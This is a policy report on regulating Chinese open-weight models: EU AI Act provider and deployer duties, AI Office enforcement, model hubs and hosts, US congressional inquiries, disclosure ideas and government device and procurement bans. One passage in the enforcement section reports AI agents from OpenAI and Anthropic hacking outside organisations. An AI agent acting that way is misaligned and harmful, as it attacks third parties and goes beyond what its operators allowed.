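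This rule exempts nearly all fine-tuners from provider duties. The exceptions would be companies that continue training a model on a huge scale, perhaps to add new languages. Companies that use the original model to generate large amounts of training data must also count the computation this takes.

The Commission accepts that few modifiers currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as companies use more computation to modify models. It defends the criterion by citing EU product law, under which a product counts as new only after important changes, and argues that a modification on this scale will probably have used enough new data to justify new documentation. Limiting the duties to large modifications also has practical benefits. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and if each one brought a full set of duties, many small European companies would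 stop adapting models and the AI Office would receive far more documents than it could read.

The objection is that the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't show how the change affects safety. Removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Such changes can matter more for safety than a long training run that teaches a model Finnish. If the original developer is in China and the modifier uses less computation than the threshold, nobody the EU can easily reach has a provider's duties for the changed model.

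The Commission has some discretion, because the one-third computing figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. It could argue that a company that strips the safeguards from a very capable model and publishes the result has met that test, however little computing it used. But an honest company would struggle to know in advance whether its changes meet the test, and a person who removes safeguards for private use doesn't place a model on the market. The rule is reasonable for the typical business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, but weak against derivatives that someone has deliberately made less safe.

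A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must meet the full systemic-risk requirements for the new one. The rule for excluded models has no similar limit on documentation, so the company in Lyon that trained nothing could have to produce more documentation than one that retrained V3 on 5 trillion tokens.

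### Companies that build with or use a model

Most European companies that use Chinese models will never be providers of a model, but they may be providers of an AI system, meaning the product built around the model. For example, a company that puts Qwen inside a customer service chatbot and sells it under its own name is the provider of that system, and a bank that uses the chatbot is a deployer.

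Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, and deployers must label deepfakes. Gao, a journalist at the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. These duties also apply to systems built on open-source models, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

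The Act's heavier duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system.

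Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruitment agency bought a general writing assistant based on Qwen and started using it to rank candidates, the agency would need a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment that the assistant meets the Act's requirements.

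To do that work, the agency needs information about the underlying model. Article 25 requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will provide. This works when the two businesses have a contract, but a company that downloaded weights from a hub has only the licence, and the developer may not respond to its requests for information.

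None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. For now, a European employer that uses a Chinese model to screen applicants must comply with the Act's transparency rules and bans, and with other laws such as the GDPR, but not with the Act's high-risk rules for hiring.

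National authorities will enforce most of these rules on systems, and many started late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay weakens the part of the Act that should be easiest to apply to foreign models, since the companies it covers are in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

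The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers when discussions are not enough.

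The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, access to the computers that host the model, and as much access as the provider's own employees have when it evaluates a model. The Commission already has the weights of an open-weight model, but it would need DeepSeek or Moonshot to cooperate to get material they have not published, such as training records and internal test results.

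The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that acts as a representative for model providers, so he sees such requests first-hand but has a commercial interest in companies taking them seriously.

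More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said only that they were across the world. Chinese developers may be among them, but none has been confirmed.

The known cases involve American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the companies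 for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

It is also unclear whether any Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. Providers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more questions.

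News reports sometimes confuse this Code with a separate one on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among the labelling code's roughly 190 signatories in August 2026, and the only Chinese signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo. Huxiu speculates that Chinese developers may fear that promoting their weights in Europe would lead Beijing to restrict the export of advanced models. Their absence from one voluntary code is weak evidence about whether they will follow the law.

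It is unclear which Chinese developers have appointed a representative under the AI Act. In 2025 DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna as its representative under the GDPR, but an appointment under Article 54 of the AI Act is a separate step. Some developers may not need one because of the open-source exemption.

The Commission probably has much more influence over some developers than others. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, and Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software with Alibaba Cloud's help. Alibaba could lose valuable customers if it were fined or banned. DeepSeek has less to lose, and collecting a fine from it would be as difficult under the AI Act as under the GDPR.

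Even if companies cooperate, the AI Office has few people to do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office, according to a reply quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either count, the unit has only slightly more employees than there are companies that received the first requests. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

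In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that large providers hesitated to share information, even the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check providers' declarations, such as those about training computation, on which the systemic-risk threshold depends.

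### What a recall could mean for downloaded weights

Recall is the AI Office's most drastic power, but it was designed for products that someone can return or switch off. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. It does not separately define the recall of a model, and the Commission's guidelines do not explain what a provider would have to do about copies that others have downloaded.

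The provider could remove the weights from its pages on Hugging Face and elsewhere, close its API to European customers, and ask hosts and known users to stop, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. If the licence allows redistribution, other people may lawfully go on sharing the model unless another rule prohibits it. The provider might therefore satisfy the Commission by doing everything in its power, even if the model remained in wide use.

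An order would achieve more before the weights are published. If the European Commission finds early evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can issue urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own platform for 11 days before it published the weights. If Europeans could use that service, the model was on the EU market while Moonshot still held the only copies. A provider of a systemic-risk model also has to notify the Commission when it foresees crossing the threshold, which may be months before release.

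That would give the AI Office time to act, if the developer sends the notification and obeys the order. Once the weights are released, the Office has very little time. Seven companies were already selling access to K3 on the day Moonshot published it.

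## Duties on model hubs, cloud hosts and American companies that use Chinese models

A government that can't compel Moonshot to respond to it still has legal power over many of the companies that distribute, run and use Moonshot's models. Hugging Face is an American company, and so are Airbnb, DoorDash and many of the hosts that sell access to Kimi and DeepSeek. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want to put duties on these companies, which the state can inspect, fine or sue.

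These companies can't redo the developer's safety work, but a hub can remove a file from its site, a host can cut off a customer, and a business can decide what to use the model for and what to tell its own customers.

### What the law asks of hubs

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the developer that uploads it, not the hub that stores it. Hugging Face can have a provider's duties for models it trains itself, such as its small SmolLM3. For other developers' models, the main EU law that applies to the hub is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Berlin's data protection commissioner used the DSA to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google.

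The DSA protects a hub from liability for illegal files that its users upload, as long as the hub removes them promptly once it knows about them. EU governments may not make a hub search everything it stores. Instead, under a system called notice and action, the hub must give people an easy way to report a file, decide on each report, and explain any removal to the uploader.

Anyone reporting a file to a hub must explain why it is illegal and give its exact web address. But the report counts as giving the hub knowledge only if a careful company could recognise that the file is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Stolen medical records in a dataset would probably meet that standard, but a complaint that Moonshot's summary of its training data is too vague probably would not, because the hub would have to interpret the AI Act to judge it. The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough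 that a model might count as illegal if its provider ignores the AI Act, but a hub could reasonably refuse to decide that on its own.

An order from a court or regulator would be clearer, and the DSA sets out how authorities can send one to a hub. Hugging Face could carry out such an order fairly easily. It already lets developers who approve each download block users with EU IP addresses, although a VPN would get round this. The Garante and the Berlin commissioner focused on DeepSeek and the app stores rather than model hubs.

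American law imposes fewer duties on model hubs. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, blocks most lawsuits that treat a website as the publisher of material a user supplied. Weights that DeepSeek uploads to a hub seem to count as such material, although most Section 230 cases have concerned posts, listings and videos. The section also protects websites that remove material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. A separate law sets up a system of notices and removals for copyright.

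Hugging Face also runs its own scans of uploads for malware and for passwords that developers have left in their files by mistake. The malware scan protects the downloader's computer, since some older model formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. It doesn't test whether the model will help someone attack other people's computers.

The company's content policy also bans some uses and materials, and its staff review reports from users. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. But models that their makers advertise as "uncensored" are still easy to find on the site.

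### How often publishers mention the AI Act

A hub could do more to help the people who download models by making publishers explain how they comply with the law, which very few publishers do now. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) examined every public model, dataset and demo application they could collect from Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

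The researchers, from the University of Passau in Germany, searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which publishers describe their work. They looked for the Act's various names and its official number. Two people separately read each match and sorted it by purpose. They agreed on about 95% of the cards before discussing the rest. False matches were excluded, such as repositories in Arosi, a language whose code is "aia".

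Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, contained a relevant mention of the Act. Of these, 1,129 were statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some publishers claimed to comply, and others told users in the EU that they were responsible for complying. The statements focused more on who was responsible than on what anyone had done to comply. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 mentioned the Act, and a third of models had no card.

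Users rarely mentioned the Act either. The researchers found only 41 discussions that did, among more than a million on the site. Fifteen alleged a violation, but a single user had opened ten of those, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them. The law affected what people could download in at least one case. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired the two image models partly to prepare for the Act.

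These figures don't measure how many publishers break the law. Most models on Hugging Face are probably too small to count as general-purpose models, and many of the larger ones may qualify for the open-source exemption. A developer can also publish its copyright policy and training summary on its own website. A better test would look only at models that clearly fall under the Act and check whether those two documents exist. Still, a company in Lyon that downloads a derivative of Qwen can't expect the model card to explain the legal position.

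Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want hubs to provide templates and an automatic check that tells publishers when they need to document compliance. They compare this with the warnings that GitHub, a site for sharing code, gives programmers about insecure components. They also suggest that hubs might face legal liability when their users don't comply, though the DSA makes that unlikely for a hub that has received no report. The check would be cheap and would apply to Chinese and European publishers alike, but it would rely on publishers telling the truth.

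### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder" and would not require customers to use Nvidia's chips. He said it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. The DSA's strictest rules for platforms start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, so Hugging Face is probably too small for them, though visitors without accounts also count toward that threshold.

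The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

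Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep Chinese models on Hugging Face, because people who run open models often buy its chips. But it depends on the US government for licences to export advanced chips, so an administration that wanted Hugging Face to drop DeepSeek could press Nvidia without passing a law. The administration has less leverage while Hugging Face is independent. Huang would find it harder to abandon his promise if regulators made it a condition of the sale. However, the Justice Department's questions concern competition, and the administration is unlikely to insist on a guarantee for Chinese models.

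### Making hosts liable for security

A cloud host has much more control than a model hub, because the model runs on the host's servers. Like the developer of a closed model, the host can suspend a customer who tries to use Kimi to break into a bank.

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the White House considered an executive order, apparently in 2025, that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped it, along with several other proposals. The account of the order comes from one anonymous source.

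Liability alone needn't amount to a ban. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from a Chinese model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a breach that costs its customers $100 million. If the host is liable, its expected cost is $1 million a year. It could buy insurance, raise its prices, or spend money on making a breach less likely. The usual argument for liability is that it gives the company best able to prevent the harm a reason to do so, without the government having to specify how.

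The guarantee is much more restrictive. No host can guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden weakness, or that its own servers are secure. A cautious cloud company would stop offering Chinese models, and its lawyers would probably advise this even if the risk were small. The source's short description also leaves open whether a host would have to pay for every breach or only for one that the model caused. Some breaches, such as when an employee leaves a customer database open to the internet, have nothing to do with where the model came from.

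A narrower rule could require hosts to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing, watch for signs of cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Hosts can do all of these things, and they would be just as useful for American open-weight models. Some customers would switch to a host abroad or run the weights themselves. But few own the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so the rule would still affect many users of the most capable models.

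### The House investigation of Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China began their investigation by questioning American companies that use Chinese models. On 29 April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the letter to Airbnb, they raised concerns that Chinese models censor political topics and have weak safeguards, and that a company using them through an API may send its customers' data to China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

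The committees gave Airbnb two weeks to list every Chinese model it was using or testing. They also asked whether it had checked the weights for security problems before using them, what it knew about the training data, and how Chinese models compared with others in its own assessments. Few companies that buy or download a model could fully answer the question about training data, because the developer hasn't published it.

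The committees wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company, on 31 July. They asked for details of its internal tests, called DashBench, and of how Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had performed against American models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*. The chairmen's tone was softer than in April, when they had accused companies of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In the July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they accepted that companies had practical reasons for choosing these models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses.

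The committees published their report on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, which was one of their three original concerns.

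DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. It counted 25 Chinese model families in significant use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. This threshold is low, since all 25 could meet it with total spending of $125,000. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a government searching payment records for Chinese models would miss both companies.

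Cursor is a better example of customers not knowing what they are using. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The committees found that the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the original model, though Cursor's technical report now names it. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It has made no decision and set no date, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

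This may be the investigation's clearest effect on a company so far, but the committees may not be solely responsible. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August and has its own reasons to prefer an American model.

The committees presented the three companies as examples of a wider trend. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post based on roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page report, found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies had broken the law.

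### State laws and companies that fine-tune

American states have passed AI safety laws, but these do little to regulate companies that fine-tune foreign models. The best known is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

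SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any fine-tuning by the developer. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation. The natural reading is that a company that fine-tunes Kimi counts only its own computation, not Moonshot's.

On that reading, almost no company that fine-tunes a model would come close to the threshold. To reach it with Composer 2, Anysphere would have needed about 30 times the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. Airbnb and DoorDash have far more than $500 million in revenue, but that doesn't matter unless they also train a model on this scale.

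New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP as its main threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but even that provision would not cover a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own customer service records.

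Both states set high thresholds because they wanted to regulate a few large developers without burdening everyone who adapts a model. The thresholds leave the same gap as the EU's one-third rule, because neither law imposes a frontier developer's duties on a company that cheaply removes a foreign model's safeguards.

Another California law, AB 2013, does apply to some companies that fine-tune models. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in California to publish a summary of their training data, including when they substantially change an existing model by fine-tuning it. But the law does not expressly require them to name the original model, so a company could describe the code it used as fine-tuning data without mentioning Kimi. If the company falsely claimed to have trained the whole model itself, ordinary laws against deceiving consumers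 might apply.

### A list of the models in a product

The House committees want to make a model's origin easier to discover. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their report contains 12 recommendations, including a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The standard would give companies a common way to record where a model came from, and the bill of materials would list the models in a product.

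The idea comes from software. A software bill of materials is a formal record of a program's components and how they relate to one another, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). These records help when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. In December 2021, for example, programmers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of free software that many companies didn't know they had, and security teams spent weeks searching their systems for Log4j.

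An entry for Composer 2 might name Kimi K2.5 as the original model and Moonshot as its developer, give the version and licence, and describe the training that Anysphere added. A hospital considering a product could check whether it contained a model that the hospital prohibited. If researchers found that Kimi K2.5 wrote insecure code in certain circumstances, Cursor's customers would know to check their code.

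An AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI product, is harder to compile than a list of software. A digital fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the list depends on each company honestly declaring which model it started with. The list must also cover datasets, safety filters and models that the product accesses over the internet, which a supplier may replace without notice. The Institute for Security and Technology supports AI bills of materials but believes they need more foundational work before companies can use them widely, CyberScoop reported.

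Contracts with large suppliers would be a sensible place to begin. A bank or hospital can refuse to buy a product if the supplier won't provide the list, and can sue if the list is false. A startup that downloads an anonymous derivative from a hub may not know the model's full history, and a law can't make the startup disclose what it can't find out. The law could at least require the startup to name the file it downloaded.

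### Telling the public who uses Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered a more public form of disclosure. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post carried the story on 18 November as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* and reported that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would publicise the risks of Chinese models while promoting American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

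There is a reasonable case for this kind of rule. It applies only to companies the government can reach, costs little compared with replacing a model, and leaves the weights available to researchers. It would also help establish how many American companies use Chinese models, which is not currently known. Customers could decide for themselves whether a model's origin matters. Some might not mind that Airbnb's assistant uses Qwen, but a defence contractor might care very much that its programmers' coding tool was built on Kimi.

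The objection to the plan is that it would embarrass companies without making anything safer. Reuters described it as a "name and shame" campaign meant to discourage the use of Chinese AI without imposing new restrictions. The plan would give the same label to a company that tested Qwen carefully and ran it on its own servers as to one that sent private messages straight to a server in China. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers. How a company runs a model is a better guide to the risk to customers' data than the model's country of origin.

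A disclosure rule would also have to specify when a model derived from a Chinese one no longer counts as Chinese. Nvidia, for example, has published reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen. If the rule ignored derivatives, a company could replace Qwen with one of these and remove the notice, while still using much of the original model. If the rule covered every derivative, companies would need the same records that a bill of materials requires.

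A badly worded notice might also fail in court. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the government had violated companies' freedom of speech by requiring them to state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The phrase meant that minerals in the products might have financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A plain statement that Airbnb uses a model developed by Alibaba would be easier to defend than a warning that implied wrongdoing.

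The stronger version of a disclosure requirement would cover important models from every country. Companies would tell buyers which model a product uses, where the model runs, what data it receives and how they tested it. This would give companies some credit for using a Chinese model carefully and expose those that use an American model carelessly. It would also do less to discourage the use of Chinese models, which is reportedly the administration's aim.

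## Keeping foreign models out of government: device bans and procurement rules

A government can decide what runs on its own computers without compelling Moonshot to do anything or asking Airbnb which models it uses. It instructs its staff, as any employer does, and chooses which products to buy. Supporters of this approach think a state should protect its own systems first, because its authority there is clearest and it doesn't have to prove that a model endangers the public.

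The House committees add that keeping Kimi out of agencies now would avoid the expense of removing it later. Delay was expensive with Huawei's equipment, which the House intelligence committee warned about in 2012, years before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which federal agencies and local police had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

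### How a device ban works

Australia's ban on DeepSeek is typical. The head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue a direction about a security risk, and the head of each government body it covers must follow it, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The government had already issued one against TikTok in 2023. Direction 001-2025, published on 4 February 2025, requires government bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and to remove any they find.

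The direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", according to Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025). These are government departments and most agencies, but not government-owned corporations such as Australia Post. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that the direction also applied to politicians and their staff.

IT departments enforce such a ban mainly by blocking the app on official phones and laptops, and the website on official networks. Personal phones are harder to control. The South Australian Government told agencies to assess the risk and consider technical controls if their staff connect their own devices to official systems.

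These methods depend on recognising DeepSeek's app or web address. They would not detect R1 if a Sydney company ran it on its own servers, under another name, in a document-summarising tool. An agency would have to ask its supplier which model the tool used.

### What the bans cover

These measures differ in whether their wording allows an agency to run DeepSeek's weights on a domestic server, though news reports usually described them all as bans on DeepSeek.

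| Place | Who acted, and when | Who or what it binds | What it names | Weights on domestic servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Home Affairs secretary, 4 February 2025 | Departments and most agencies | DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Unclear; a downloaded model could count as a product |
| Czech Republic | National cyber agency, July 2025 | Organisations under the cybersecurity law | DeepSeek products, apps, websites and API | Exempt if run locally with no contact with DeepSeek |
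| Taiwan | Digital ministry, 31 January 2025 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's AI service | Unclear; the stated concern was data crossing the border |
| South Korea | Individual ministries, February 2025 | Ministry computers | Access to DeepSeek's service | Not affected by a block on the service |
| Texas | Governor, 31 January 2025 | State-issued devices | DeepSeek, with several other Chinese apps | Not clearly covered |
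| New York | Governor, 10 February 2025 | Devices and networks run by the state's IT office | The DeepSeek application | Not clearly covered |
| Virginia | Governor, 11 February 2025 | State devices and networks | The DeepSeek application and website | Not clearly covered |

The Czech warning is the most precise. It exempts DeepSeek's open models if their code is available for analysis and an organisation runs them locally without contacting the company's servers. Organisations under the cybersecurity law must take the warning into account when they assess their risks, but it does not ban DeepSeek. The Czech government separately prohibited DeepSeek in the state administration.

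Victoria has the broadest definition. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* includes anything "supplied directly or indirectly by DeepSeek". A Melbourne host that sells access to R1 is arguably supplying DeepSeek's product indirectly, even though it sends nothing to China.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek's service on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A ministry that downloaded the model's weights to its own server could run the model without connecting to that service.

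Most of these measures name only one developer. Western Australia's position, for example, "does not extend to the use of other AI products", which remained under the state's general AI policy (WA Government, 2025). In January 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott took a broader approach, adding many Chinese companies, including Alibaba, to the state's list of prohibited technologies.

### What American federal law covers

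The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and other federal bodies soon set their own restrictions. Congress and the administration have since added rules for the military, intelligence agencies and civilian agencies, and each rule defines DeepSeek differently.

The military rule is in the annual defence policy law for fiscal year 2026. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Defense Department 30 days from enactment in December 2025 to remove "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek from its systems. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. Because the law refers to AI and not to an app, it covers DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon server with no internet connection.

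Section 1532 does much less to restrict other Chinese developers. It required the defence secretary only to consider guidance against models from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' influence, and companies on certain US government lists. The guidance would apply to models the secretary considers a national security risk. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are all based in China, so the secretary could exclude their models without a new law.

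The statute automatically bans only AI linked to DeepSeek and High Flyer, but some summaries overstate the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on systems from all four countries, and the law firm Freshfields also includes those systems in its definition of banned AI.

The same act has a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA) requires standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. An agency could argue that weights on its own server are neither an application nor a service.

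In an order dated 24 July 2026 but not made public until October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). This appears to cover products that run DeepSeek's weights on US servers, and probably those built on a derivative model. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek for their own purposes.

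An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception within 60 days of the order and give a compelling reason, such as a mission it could not otherwise carry out. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Agencies may have received the order before then, but a supplier that first learned of it from the notice would have been too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

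Two bills would go further, but Congress has not passed either of them:

- The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would cover executive agencies generally. The Senate version defines its target as the DeepSeek application or a successor from High Flyer or a company it owns, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing it. The DHS order already does more for civilian agencies, because it covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek.
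- The No Adversarial AI Act would create a public list of AI developed in countries the United States treats as adversaries, including China, and bar agencies from buying or using it. Agencies could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions, and a company could leave the list by showing that no adversary controls it. In October, the bill's sponsor John Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed", in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

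The list would avoid the need to name one company at a time, but officials would have to update it as developers release new models and others rename them.

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was still pending in early December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) described provisions in the drafts on autonomous weapons, reports of AI incidents and competition among suppliers, but mentioned no new ban on Chinese models. Its list is incomplete, and negotiators could still add a ban.

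### How contracts extend the rules to private companies

Officials extend government device bans to contractors through their contracts, because the bans do not cover contractors automatically. For example, Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022, and a 2023 contract clause extended the ban to devices that contractors use for federal work. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), regulators could do the same with DeepSeek, perhaps without exempting small purchases or ordinary commercial products.

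Section 1532 bars defence contractors from using DeepSeek's AI to perform a defence contract, though it doesn't stop them from using it for unrelated work. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations or mission-critical functions.

The DHS order uses a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council of federal agencies recommends excluding a supplier, and the secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence can then order it, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains. The first public order, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company, from some intelligence work. Contractors could not supply Acronis products to the affected agencies under new or modified contracts, according to Inside Government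 Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Under federal regulations in the eCFR, such orders apply only to government bodies and their contractors and subcontractors.

Because these suppliers are so large, a procurement rule could also change what private customers receive. In July 2026 Cotton (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products. If Microsoft used DeepSeek there, it would have to keep the model out of the version it sold to civilian agencies, and it might drop the model for private customers too rather than maintain two versions.

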